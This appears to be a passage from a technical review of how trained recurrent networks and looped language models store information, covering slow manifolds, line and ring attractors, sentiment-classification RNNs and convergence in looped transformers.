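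As the relevant input rises from −0.015 to 0.020, the network passes through four saddle-node bifurcations, so the boundary does not simply slide from one side to the other. Two of the bifurcations each create a pair of fixed points, and the other two each destroy a pair. The stable point near the origin exists only within this input range, which includes the weakest inputs used in training, ±0.009. The network may therefore still have a stable undecided state when the evidence is that weak.

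Marraffa and colleagues also report that the direction of the input along the slow curve does not determine the choice. For a relevant input of 0.036, it even pointed towards the wrong choice. They present this as support for their moving-boundary explanation, but it fits the 2013 account equally well. Mante and colleagues had already found that an input's projection onto the line does not predict its lasting effect, because that effect depends on the selection vector. Contradicting them would require showing that the projection onto the selection vector predicts the wrong effect.

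### Weak, brief and noisy evidence

The two accounts fit together if we add the selection vector's product s = wᵀi to the equation of motion on the slow curve. As an illustration, with numbers not taken from the network, let

dη/dt = s − 0.04η(η² − ¼)(η² − 1)

where η is the position along the curve. Without input there are stable states at 0 and at the two choices, ±1, with unstable points at ±½ between them. The time constant at the middle state is 100. An ideal line attractor would obey dη/dt = s between its ends at ±1. The table shows the position that each reaches.

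| Evidence | Ideal line, t = 10 | Slow curve, t = 10 | Ideal line, t = 1,000 | Slow curve, t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pulse that moves η to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| A pulse that moves η to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Constant input of 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Constant input of 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

At t = 10, the ideal line and the slow curve are almost indistinguishable. By t = 1,000, the effect of the smaller pulse has faded on the slow curve, while the larger pulse has led to a full decision. Weak constant evidence eventually produces a decision on the ideal line, but on the slow curve the state stalls at 0.11, where the leak cancels the input.

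Noise gives a similar result. If random input gives η a standard deviation of 0.01 after one time unit on the ideal line, the standard deviation is about 0.03 in both systems after 10 units. After 1,000 units it is 0.32 on the ideal line but only about 0.07 on the slow curve, because the leak keeps pulling the state back to the middle. On the slow curve, the weight of evidence also depends on when it arrives. Near the middle, old evidence fades, so recent evidence counts more. Beyond ±½, the state moves away from the boundary, so early evidence counts more. On the ideal line, all evidence counts equally until the state reaches an end.

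The accounts mostly describe different time spans. The line attractor and the selection vector predict the effect of a pulse while drift is negligible. The fixed points on the slow curve predict where the network ends up if the input stays constant for long enough. Neither is enough for a trial of intermediate length. In the original 2013 network, the position at the end of a trial still depended on the strength of the evidence, so the state had not yet settled into a choice. The equation of motion on the curve would capture this dependence, which a list of final states and their boundaries would miss.

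The two accounts do conflict over what happens when the evidence stops. A true line attractor would hold any partial total, whereas the slow curve holds only a few values. One could settle the question for any given network by placing the full network at many positions along the curve, switching off the sensory inputs and running it for much longer than a trial. The answer may differ between networks, as the two variants in the 2013 paper suggest. Neither account is directly established for the monkeys, whose trials contained less than a second of evidence.

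### Where the method cannot start

The theory of spectral submanifolds requires a hyperbolic fixed point, which an exact line attractor lacks. Haller and Ponsioen illustrate what can go wrong at a neutral eigenvalue with an adapted example of Leonhard Euler's:

dx/dt = −x²

dy/dt = −y + x

Matching coefficients gives the curve y = x + x² + 2x³ + 6x⁴ + ..., where the coefficient of xⁿ is (n − 1)!. The series diverges for every nonzero x. For positive x there are infinitely many invariant curves, which differ by multiples of exp(−1/x). They all have the same Taylor series and are equally smooth, so smoothness can no longer be used to choose one. The curves nearly coincide at x = 0.1, where exp(−1/x) is 0.00005, but at x = 1 it is 0.37. A model built on one of them would therefore be arbitrary away from the fixed point.

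The choice of invariant curve matters less when the slow eigenvalue is nearly neutral. If the slow eigenvalue is −0.01 and the fast ones are near −1, the candidate curves agree to about the hundredth order, so they all have the same fifth-order polynomial approximation.

The eigenvalues must also be non-resonant. If the fast eigenvalue in the worked example were −2 instead of −2.5, it would be exactly twice the slow eigenvalue, so matching coefficients would require −2h = −2h + 1, which has no solution. In general, for a stable fixed point, no eigenvalue outside the chosen set may equal a sum of two or more eigenvalues from it, repeats allowed. Haller and Ponsioen require this only for sums of up to σ terms, where σ is the fastest decay rate outside the set divided by the slowest inside it, rounded down. At unstable points the condition is stricter and covers sums of all the eigenvalues.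 Exact resonance is unlikely in a trained network, but near-resonance makes the coefficients large and the polynomial less reliable.

The method cannot start from a ghost, but it can sometimes reach one from elsewhere. In the illustrative equation, the middle stable state merges with the unstable point to its right when s reaches about 0.00177. At s = 0.0018 both points are gone, but they leave a ghost near η = 0.27 that takes about 3,400 time units to cross. An unstable fixed point still exists near η = −0.61, and the manifold that starts there runs through the ghost to the positive choice. The method could not reach a ghost this way in a network with no fixed point on the slow curve.

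Because fixed points disappeared, Marraffa and colleagues also could not fit a single model for all values of the relevant input. They used Fenichel's theorem to show that the slow curve survives the bifurcations, with a separate centre-manifold argument at the bifurcation itself. But they had to start the curve from different points for negative, near-zero and positive evidence, and so use different polynomials.

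The remaining condition is smoothness, which tanh networks satisfy. Networks whose units have thresholds do not, but the algorithm in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* can trace the boundaries between their choices. Noise is allowed if it is weak and bounded, so Marraffa and colleagues discarded random draws beyond three standard deviations. With such noise, the stable point becomes a moving trajectory, and its slow curve moves with it. They have not yet applied the method to brain recordings, which would first require a workable model of the noise in neural activity.

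## Networks trained to remember an angle

The slow curve in the decision network had an end for each choice. A network that stores an angle needs a slow curve that closes on itself, because a full turn brings the angle back to its starting value. In an ideal ring attractor, every point on this curve is a fixed point. Training is too imprecise to achieve this, so trained networks differ in how their activity drifts around the ring.

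Drift around the ring typically follows one of two patterns. If the flow reverses direction somewhere, it must reverse again before completing the loop, so stable points and saddles alternate around the ring in equal numbers. If it never reverses, the state circulates in a limit cycle, a periodic orbit that attracts nearby states.

### Two tasks and five kinds of network

Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on an integration task, which requires continually updating an angle, and a saccade task, which requires only holding one. In the integration task, the network receives a randomly varying angular velocity and must output the sine and cosine of the current angle at each of 256 steps. A mapping learned along with the other weights sets the network's initial activity according to the starting angle. In the saccade task, the network receives the position of a target on a circle and must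 output that position after a cue, which comes 50 to 400 steps later. Each saccade trial lasts 512 steps.

Three of the five kinds of network were plain recurrent networks whose units used tanh, tanh cut off below zero, or a ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The other two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which multiplicative factors called gates control how much of its old activity a unit keeps at each step. For each kind, Ságodi and colleagues trained ten networks at each of three sizes, with 64, 128 and 256 units, or half as many for the LSTMs to match the number of parameters. During training, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every unit at each step. They analyzed only networks with a normalized squared error below 1 percent on new trials.

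### Tracing the ring by simulation

Minimizing the speed finds isolated states, so Ságodi and colleagues simulated each network to find a whole curve of slow states. They ran 1,024 trajectories without noise, starting with inputs from the task and continuing for 16 times the length of a trial. From each trajectory, they kept the stretches where the speed was below a thousandth of its highest value. They then selected the slow states whose outputs were closest to chosen points on the target circle and fitted a smooth closed curve through those states.

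They then computed the direction of the flow at 1,024 points along the curve. There is a fixed point wherever the direction reverses. It is stable if the flow on both sides points towards it and a saddle if the flow points away. Finally, they computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian along the curve. If the curve is a slow manifold, the largest real part should stay near zero and the second largest should be well below it.

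The first steps do not prove that a ring exists. The fitting procedure always produces a closed curve, and some states pass the speed cutoff in any network that settles down. For example, in a network with a single stable fixed point and no slow directions, activity falls below a thousandth of its initial speed after about seven time constants. Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can pick up such transients when fast and slow rates are too similar. The most important evidence is therefore the eigenvalue gap, which is clear in the two example networks whose spectra they plot. They also report that long simulations ended at the stable points they had located from the flow reversals.

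### Equal errors at first, unequal errors later

Most of the networks had a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, and the number of fixed points varied widely. A less common solution to the saccade task was a slow torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Activity circles around the tube of the doughnut, while its position around the hole stores the angle. This solution has several stable limit cycles, each corresponding to one remembered angle, and the circling has little effect on the output. A limit cycle that ran around the hole would instead make the remembered angle drift from its starting value.

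Over the 256 steps of a training trial, the average error in the integration task stayed below the maximum drift speed multiplied by the elapsed time. This bound always holds for states on the curve, so the agreement mainly confirms that Ságodi and colleagues traced the curves accurately. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps could have very different errors later, which is a more informative result.

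The state eventually reaches a stable point, and the final error depends on the number of stable points. If a ring has N evenly spaced stable angles, each attracts the angles within 180/N degrees of it, so the average final error is 90/N degrees. This is 22.5 degrees with four stable angles and 5.6 degrees with 16. In the trained networks, the final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

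The supplement's error bound of 2π/N radians, for a ring with N fixed points in total, holds only if the points are evenly spaced. If all the stable angles lie close together, the average error can approach 90 degrees however many there are. Ságodi and colleagues also use a measure that accounts for spacing, the entropy of the sizes of the regions that lead to each stable point. Eight regions preserve three bits of information about the original angle if they are equal in size, and less otherwise.

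The same approach works for more than one angle. Networks trained to integrate two angular velocities at once formed a slow torus, with one direction around it for each angle. Their combined error also stayed below the limit set by the drift speed.

### Six neurons for a fly's heading

The model of the fruit fly's heading shows where the fixed points come from. It has six neurons with preferred headings 60 degrees apart, and the input hⱼ to neuron j obeys

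τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/6) Σₖ [J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)] [hₖ]₊ + c

Here θⱼ is the preferred heading, c is a constant input, and [ ]₊ again sets negative values to zero. Ságodi and colleagues use J_E = 4 and J_I = −2.4, so each neuron excites itself and inhibits the others, most strongly those with opposite headings.

Suppose that the neurons at −60, 0 and 60 degrees are active. Let S be the amplitude of the part of the activity that is proportional to sin θ, which determines how far the heading lies from 0. Adding up the inputs gives

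τ dS/dt = −(1 − J_E/4)S

At J_E = 4 the right-hand side is zero, so S does not change and the network can hold any heading between −30 and 30 degrees. At 30 degrees the neuron at −60 falls silent and the one at 120 becomes active. The same calculation applies to the next 60 degrees. The six straight segments form a hexagon of fixed points.

Reducing J_E by 1 percent, to 3.96, makes the middle of each side a stable point with a time constant of 100τ and creates a saddle near each corner, for 12 fixed points in all. Increasing J_E by 1 percent instead puts the saddles in the middles of the sides and the stable points near the corners.

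Ságodi and colleagues changed all 36 weights independently, by random amounts with a variance of 0.01. For any given set of active neurons the equations are linear, so they could find every fixed point by going through all possible sets. The equations explain why the number they found, between 2 and 12, doesn't depend on the size of the change. If ε is the size, the drift along one side is approximately

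dS/dt = ε(a + bS)

where a and b depend only on the relative changes to the weights. The drift is zero at S = −a/b, from which ε has disappeared. A side can have at most one such point, and one more near each corner brings the maximum to 12. This argument relies on the straight segments. In a ring model with tanh units, the number of fixed points can change with the size of the perturbation.

Weight changes that turn this ring into a limit cycle seem, from the equations, to be rare but to have nonzero probability, whereas Ságodi and colleagues give them probability zero. In the full model, a turning signal rotates the heading by switching on extra weights proportional to sin(θⱼ − θₖ). If a small amount of these weights is added permanently, the heading moves in the same direction on all six sides, and a much smaller random change to the weights cannot stop the rotation. A range of weight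 changes therefore produces a limit cycle.

### A ring with two fixed points

A ring that is not a limit cycle has at least two fixed points, unless they are at a bifurcation. Marraffa and colleagues found this minimal structure in a network of 256 units trained on many tasks, where an apparent ring attractor consisted of two fixed points joined by two paths. If the ring attracts nearby states and both points are hyperbolic, one must be a saddle and the other stable. Two paths leave the saddle, one on each side along its single unstable direction, and both end at the stable point.

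Each part of this structure survives small changes to the weights. Hyperbolic fixed points move slightly but don't vanish, and the paths out of the saddle shift only slightly over any finite time. The shifted paths still reach the stable point because it attracts every state close enough to it. The ring can lose both of its fixed points only if they merge, and it may then become a limit cycle with a ghost, a slow region near where they merged.

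Although the ring's structure is robust, it has only one stable angle, so the network eventually loses all information about the angle it stored. How long that takes depends on the speed along the two paths, which the list of fixed points and connections does not specify.

### Do gates break the ring?

Researchers disagree about whether gated networks can form a good ring at all. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, analysed the GRU as a differential equation:

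dh/dt = (1 − z) ⊙ (tanh(U(r ⊙ h) + b) − h)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit. The reset gate r controls how strongly past activity drives each unit, and the update gate z controls how fast the unit changes. Both depend on h and lie between 0 and 1. Since 1 − z is always positive, the update gate cannot create or remove fixed points, only slow the flow between them. With more than one unit, though, slowing a stabilizing unit more than a destabilizing one can make a stable fixed point unstable, so Jordan and colleagues' conclusion that the update gate leaves the pattern of trajectories unchanged isn't quite right in that case.

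Jordan and colleagues trained GRUs with two units to predict the next 29 steps of a time series from its starting point. The networks learned an oscillation and a short stretch of a line attractor, but when the data came from a ring attractor they settled into a finite set of fixed points. The error fell as the number of units rose to 4, 8 and 16. Jordan and colleagues infer that GRUs cannot learn a continuous attractor, seemingly at any finite size. However, their evidence comes from training small networks, and plain networks don't learn exact continuous attractors either. Memory depends on how slowly the state drifts, and the improvement with size suggests that larger GRUs drift less.

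The larger gated networks that Ságodi and colleagues trained are consistent with this interpretation. Both the GRUs and the LSTMs formed slow rings with alternating stable points and saddles, and their errors were comparable to those of the plain networks.

*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* uses close variants of the same two tasks but reaches a more negative conclusion. On the integration task, its GRUs and LSTMs also formed alternating stable points and saddles, which the paper describes as a shattered ring. Ságodi and colleagues call the same structure an approximate continuous attractor, so much of the disagreement is about terminology.

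The two studies' results do differ in two ways. First, fewer than half of the gated networks in the newer study produced a usable ring, defined as one covering at least a quarter of all angles. Ságodi and colleagues excluded networks with errors above 1 percent, which may explain part of this difference. Second, the newer study's GRUs and LSTMs did not learn the saccade task at any of the three learning rates tried. Ságodi and colleagues also trained gated networks on this task, but don't report separately how many learned it.

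### Dividing instead of gating

The alternative that the newer study proposes is divisive normalization, in which the overall activity of a group of neurons divides the response of each one. Many parts of the cortex show this effect. In the model, excitatory units R receive recurrent and external input, and inhibitory units G divide it:

τ_R dR/dt = −R + (J f(R) + I)/(η + G)

τ_G dG/dt = −G + W f(R)

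J and W are matrices of positive weights, f is tanh or a ReLU, I is the external input, and the positive constant η prevents division by zero. When activity rises, G rises too and reduces the drive. About 90 percent of these networks formed a usable ring. After the networks were trained on the saccade task, nearly all their fixed points were marginal, meaning that the largest eigenvalue modulus was within 0.001 of 1. Another published model with divisive normalization gave similar results.

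A ring of marginal points is not necessarily continuous, because a modulus of 0.999 corresponds to a time constant of about 1,000 steps, twice the length of a trial. The study located these points at reversals of the flow, so activity still drifts towards some of them and away from others. "Marginal" therefore means that the drift near the point is slow. The threshold for counting a point as marginal also affects the results for the integration task, where saddles outnumbered stable points. Attracting and repelling reversals must alternate around a ring, so an excess of saddles means either that many attracting points were counted as marginal or that some points repel activity off the ring.

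*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* attributes the gated networks' failure on the saccade task to their bias towards discrete stable states. One of its experiments casts doubt on this explanation. With subtraction in place of division, the network still learned both tasks, with similar or slightly lower errors. Its ring had many discrete stable points on the integration task, while the points were marginal on the saccade task. So a network can learn the saccade task and form a flat ring without division, and discrete stable points don't prevent accurate integration over the length of a trial.

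The starting conditions may matter more. At the start of training, units in the divisive network keep about 90 percent of their activity at each step, a time constant of 9.5 steps. The initial bias of the GRUs' update gate corresponds to keeping only 73 percent, a time constant of 3.2 steps. Over delays of up to 400 steps, this difference could determine whether training finds any useful signal. Training GRUs that start with the longer time constant would test this.

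### Pinning, drift and diffusion

*Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks* (Mo, 2026) separates three ways a stored angle can go wrong. In pinning, the angle moves to one of a few stable values. In steady drift, it keeps rotating in one direction. In diffusion, noise makes it wander at random, even if the ring is perfect. The table gives an example of each, with illustrative numbers. The growth rate is the long-run exponential rate at which two nearby angles separate, so it is negative if they merge.

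| | Pinning | Steady drift | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion of the angle θ, in radians | dθ/dt = −0.0025 sin(4θ) | dθ/dt = 0.0025 | Random, with a standard deviation of 0.01 after one time unit |
| Growth rate | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error at t = 100 | 8.6° | 14° | 4.6° |
| Average error at t = 1,000 | 22.5° | 143° | 14° |

Steady drift has a growth rate of zero even if its speed varies around the ring. Suppose that dθ/dt = εω(θ), where ε is small and ω is never zero. A small gap δ between two angles then changes as

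δ(t)/δ(0) = ω(θ(t))/ω(θ(0))

If ω varies between 0.5 and 1.5, the gap never grows or shrinks by more than a factor of three, so its long-run exponential growth rate is zero. The stored angles rotate together, so they stay distinct but become wrong. An observer who knew how much time had passed could still work out the original angle, but a fixed output cannot correct for the rotation.

The growth rate does not measure diffusion either, for a similar reason. On a uniform ring, two angles that receive the same noise both wander from their original values but stay the same distance apart.

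A near-zero growth rate rules out fast pinning but not slow pinning. At a rate of −0.0001, a small gap shrinks by only 2.5 percent over a 256-step trial, yet the angle eventually reaches one of the same few stable values. The growth rate also does not determine the final error. The equation dθ/dt = −0.01 sin θ has the same growth rate as the pinning example in the table but only one stable angle, so its average final error is 90 degrees instead of 22.5.

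Mo proves that small differences in angle neither grow nor shrink exponentially if a network treats all angles alike, meaning that rotating its state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then rotating it. This symmetry rules out pinning but allows steady drift and diffusion.

When the symmetry is imperfect, the damage depends on how the errors reach the memory. Take a memory direction that each update should leave unchanged and a side direction that it multiplies by ρ, where ρ is less than 1. After small changes to the network, the factor along the memory direction is approximately

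1 + a + bc/(1 − ρ)

Here, a is a direct change to the memory direction, c is leakage from the memory into the side direction, and b is leakage back. With ρ = 0.5, a direct change of 0.01 alters the memory by 1 percent per step, while leakages of 0.01 each way alter it by only 0.02 percent. In Mo's experiments, doubling the direct damage doubled the change in growth rate, and doubling the leakage roughly quadrupled it. In the formula, leakage does more harm when the eigenvalue gap, 1 − ρ, is small.

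The rate at which noise makes the angle diffuse depends on the ring's size and how the network reads out the angle. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 along a circular ring of radius 10 moves the angle by about 0.01 radians, and doubling the radius would halve this. Mo tested a training objective that reduces the effect of noise on the decoded memory, using 20 pairs of networks that each stored two angles. In every pair, the objective improved memory after 256 steps with noise, without a meaningful loss of accuracy when there was no noise. Training with noise also improved memory under noise but increased the noise-free error.

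Reducing pinning can leave a memory more exposed to diffusion. In long simulations, *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* found that angles on its flat rings wandered at random, while the discrete stable points of the subtractive network limited the error. With the noise in the table, the average error on a perfectly flat ring reaches 11 degrees after about 600 time units. On a ring with eight evenly spaced stable angles, the average error stays at about 11 degrees as long as noise rarely pushes the state past a saddle, so this ring is more accurate for memories that must last longer than about 600 time units.

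## Networks that read text

A network that judges a review word by word needs to store only one number, a running score of how favourable the review has been so far. In 2019, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* found that trained recurrent networks store this score as a position along a line of approximate fixed points. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language tasks, but the result is still one of the best-documented examples of a line attractor in networks trained on real-world data.

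The study used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, also taken from film reviews. It trained four types of network on each collection: LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and a simpler gated design called the update-gate network. The most detailed results come from an LSTM trained on the Yelp reviews.

A search for slow points with the input set to zero found about 500 approximate fixed points in each architecture. They lay along a curve with favourable scores at one end and unfavourable ones at the other. When the input stopped, the network's speed fell almost to zero within a few steps. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest pattern at these points had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the rest decayed faster. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175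 words, the slowest pattern retains 84 percent of the first word's effect, while the next two retain 17 percent.

### How one word moves the score

Near a fixed point, the linearized network obeys

δ(t+1) = Jδ(t) + Bx(t)

where x is the vector that represents the current word, and B, the input Jacobian, contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. A word that comes k steps before the end changes the final state by

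JᵏBx = Σₐ λₐᵏ vₐ(wₐᵀBx)

where vₐ and wₐ are the right and left eigenvectors for eigenvalue λₐ, scaled so that wₐᵀvₐ = 1. For the slowest pattern λ is almost 1, so the word moves the state along v by about wᵀBx, wherever in the review it occurs. The selection vector in the decision network works in the same way. In the Yelp LSTM, wᵀBx had one sign for favourable words such as "great" and the opposite sign for unfavourable ones such as "bad", and it was close to zero for neutral words. At every fixed point, v pointed along the line.

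The network's score is therefore roughly a sum of one fixed contribution per word. A much simpler model, the bag of words, computes exactly such a sum and ignores word order. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each model classified correctly.

| | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.4 | 88.5 | 79.7 |
| Plain network | 93.0 | 87.1 | 78.1 |
| Update-gate network | 95.7 | 88.0 | 77.7 |
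| GRU | 95.8 | 86.9 | 80.3 |
| LSTM | 95.1 | 86.9 | 80.1 |

On the IMDB reviews, no network did better than the bag of words, and on the Yelp reviews the best network beat it by about 2.5 percentage points. This supports the study's conclusion that the networks mostly count favourable and unfavourable words.

The linearized LSTM reproduced the full network well for one step but not for a whole review. When it was given the true state and linearized at the nearest fixed point, it predicted the next state with an error of about 10 percent. This error is relative to the size of the whole state, not the size of the step, so if a word changes the state by only a few percent, predicting no change would be more accurate. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the full one. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only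 about 3 percent less accurate than the LSTM, so a linear system can classify reviews nearly as well, but linearizing the LSTM at its fixed points does not produce such a system.

### "Not" and "extremely"

Adding up a fixed contribution from each word cannot capture how "not" changes the meaning of "good" in "not good". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review and found that the accuracy of a trained GRU fell by about 4 percent, to near that of the bag-of-words model. They traced the difference to words such as "not" and "extremely", which briefly push the state off the line attractor to places where the network responds differently to the words that follow.

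A small example, with made-up numbers, shows why linearizing on the line misses this. Let s be the score and m the displacement from the line:

s(t+1) = s(t) + [1 − 2m(t)]x(t)

m(t+1) = 0.7m(t) + n(t)

Here x is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for neutral words, and n is 1 for "not" and 0 otherwise. Without input, every state with m = 0 is a fixed point. "Not" raises m from 0 to 1, so a "good" right after it changes the score by −1 instead of +1. With one neutral word in between, the change is −0.4, and with three it is +0.31. But in the linearization at m = 0 and x = 0, which is s(t+1) = s(t) + x(t), "not" has no effect on the score, because its effect comes from the product of m and x, a second-order term.

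Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore recalculated the input Jacobian at the displaced state h that the network reaches just after "not" or "extremely":

F(h, x) − F(h, 0) ≈ B(h)x

This approximation is still linear in the next word, but not in the state. It reproduced about 92 percent of the response of a GRU trained on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the values of the next four. The Jacobian J at the fixed points was still useful for describing how the state's displacement fades. Removing one fast-decaying pattern from the displaced state eliminated the effect of "extremely", and removing a pair of oscillating patterns eliminated that of "not".

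Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed B in the GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Most changed it very little. Those with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" and, less obviously, "zero" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance in the displacements these words caused. Along these directions, the state returned to the line with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Less than a tenth of the slower-decaying displacement remains after ten words, so "not" affects only the next few words. When they removed both directions from the state at every step, the network no longer handled negation and emphasis but still added up the values of individual words.

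The network also gives extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review. Its initial state lies off the line, in a position similar to the one "extremely" produces, so early words count for more. Late words count for more because part of each word's effect on the output takes about 50 words to fade. Neither effect matters much for accuracy. Removing the first led to 68 more errors on the test set, or 0.17 percent of the reviews, and removing the second led to 20 more.

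The changes in B also turned out to be simple. Near a point p on the line,

B(h) ≈ B(p) + Σᵢ [mᵢᵀ(h − p)]Aᵢ

where each mᵢ is a direction away from the line and each Aᵢ is a fixed matrix. One such term captured 83 percent of the variation in B, and three captured 98 percent. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then gave a bag-of-words model a similar mechanism, in which certain words temporarily change the weights of those that follow. With extra terms for the start and end of a review, its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 percent, against 95.84 for the GRU. This is the strongest evidence for their account, because the mechanism recovers about nine tenths of the GRU's advantage when built into a model that lacked it.

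### More than two labels

With more than two labels, the network has to keep more than one number, and Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* that the labels determine how many. If a text belongs to exactly one of N topics, the network converts N scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, so N − 1 numbers are enough. In networks that sorted news articles, the approximate fixed points filled a triangle when there were three topics and a tetrahedron when there were four. In artificial languages with up to ten topics, N − 1 dimensions captured more than 95 percent of the variance in the network's activity.

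If the labels are independent, as when a text can express admiration, approval, both or neither, the network needs one number for each label. For these two emotions, the fixed points formed roughly a square. For star ratings, the networks used a plane, although the ratings from one to five can be ordered along a line. One dimension of the plane corresponded roughly to how favourable a word was and the other to how strong it was, which allowed "okay" to count as evidence for three stars. In each case, the number of slow patterns matched the dimension of the shape, and a clear gap separated their time constants from those of the other patterns.

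Counts of how often each word appears under each label predicted these dimensions. The match also depends on training. A strong penalty on large weights can flatten the shape. Aitken and colleagues also had to balance the number of texts per label before the emotion networks behaved as expected.

### Short reviews and long inputs

Linearization worked well in these networks partly because the texts were short compared with the slowest time constant. Activity also returned to the line within a few steps, so most words acted on a state close to a fixed point. The line curved little, and the slow eigenvector pointed along it everywhere, so a word had much the same effect wherever the state was. The average word vector was almost zero, so fixed points computed without input still described the network as it read.

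These results don't show what would happen with a much longer text. The 2019 study calculates time constants as |1/ln|λ||, which is always positive, so a value of 1,000 words could mean an eigenvalue of 0.999 or 1.001. Over 175 words, the first shrinks a displacement to 84 percent of its original size and the second enlarges it to 119 percent. Over 5,000 words, the first leaves less than 1 percent, while the second would multiply the displacement by almost 150 if the linear equation continued to hold. The score would fade in the first system and drift to an extreme in the second, as in the two-unit network.

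The tests also did not distinguish exact fixed points from slow ones. The study counted a state as a fixed point if its squared step length divided by the number of units was below 10⁻⁸. In a network of 256 units, this allows a step of up to 0.0016 per word, or 0.28 over an average review if the drift continues in one direction. Aitken and colleagues define their fixed points as states that barely move over the length of a typical text. That definition is adequate for explaining how a network classifies the text, but the line could still contain only a few true fixed points, like the slow curve in the decision network. Running the networks for thousands of steps without input would show whether it does.

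More recent work on a similar task did find isolated points. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. They started their search from more than 25,000 states and accepted only points where the network's state moves by at most 0.00014 in one step. In each of the four networks for which they list results, they found 3 to 5 stable points and 4 to 16 saddles.

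Each of these networks had fewer stable points than intents, but the states at the ends of the requests formed seven distinct clusters, so the clusters cannot all be stable points. The networks work because they answer before their activity settles. If they ran long enough after the request with no further input, they would confuse some of the intents, unless the search missed some stable points or the networks have other attractors, such as cycles.

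The activity also often occupied fewer than the six dimensions that Aitken and colleagues' rule predicts for seven classes. In a second dataset, of enquiries about air travel, nearly three quarters of the examples were about flights. Most of the rare intents shared one crowded region of state space. The network was 93.7 percent accurate overall but misclassified every enquiry about meals, after training on only six of them.

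### Language models that repeat their layers

An ordinary transformer passes a text once through a stack of different layers. A looped language model instead applies the same block of layers many times, so the state at each word evolves as a discrete-time dynamical system in which each loop is one time step. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues examined these dynamics in Huginn, a model that begins from a random state and receives the text again at every loop. The state settled for many words, but it circled for some, such as the "3" in an arithmetic problem about a three-egg omelette, and drifted steadily in one direction for others, such as "wrong" in one user's question. They suggest that the drift could allow the model to count loops, though they tested only a few examples and did not check whether the model uses it in this way.

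Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured how common these motions are in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They ran Huginn for 128 loops on every question in the GSM8K test set of school mathematics problems. Without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the question), about 0.02 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) failed to settle. With the long prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of circling, 0.14 percent of tokens failed to settle, and 2.8 percent of questions contained at least one such token.

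These figures show that large circles and drifts are rare, but they don't rule out small ones. Blayney and colleagues counted a token as settled if its state pointed within about 18 degrees of its final direction in at least 90 percent of the loops they considered, so a slow drift or small circle within that range would count as settled. They caution that the exact percentages depend heavily on thresholds they chose by eye.

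Their comparison of four models shows why small steps are not enough to establish a fixed point. Huginn and two others approached their final states quickly, but the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting even though its steps became small. If the nth step has length 1/n, for example, the 128th is shorter than 0.01, but the state can still move another 2.3 between loops 128 and 1,280. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses a threshold of 2 percent change per loop to study when Huginn's tokens converge, and finds that later tokens can converge before earlier ones. However, a state that kept growing by 2 percent per loop in the same direction would double in size in 35 loops.

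Stability matters when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. In earlier tests, extra loops made Ouro's answers worse but did not harm Huginn's. Blayney and colleagues tested the role of stability directly by training small models in which a number ρ controls how much of the state carries over from one loop to the next. With ρ = 0.25, the models remained stable well beyond the 16 loops used in training. With ρ = 1, which makes the carried-over part neutral, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

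For this reason, *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats stable fixed points as desirable. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that much less can be derived when the largest eigenvalue modulus is exactly 1. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, extends the analysis at this boundary by keeping the second-order term.

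Kim trained tiny looped transformers to classify a signal as positive or negative and to store that decision after the signal ended. All 15 networks in the main experiment were perfectly accurate. Kim then applied increasingly strong evidence against each network's stored decision. In some networks, the stable point for that decision merged with a saddle and left a ghost. In another, the point became unstable but did not vanish, and the state circled it about once every 42 loops. The outcome depended mostly on the random initial weights.

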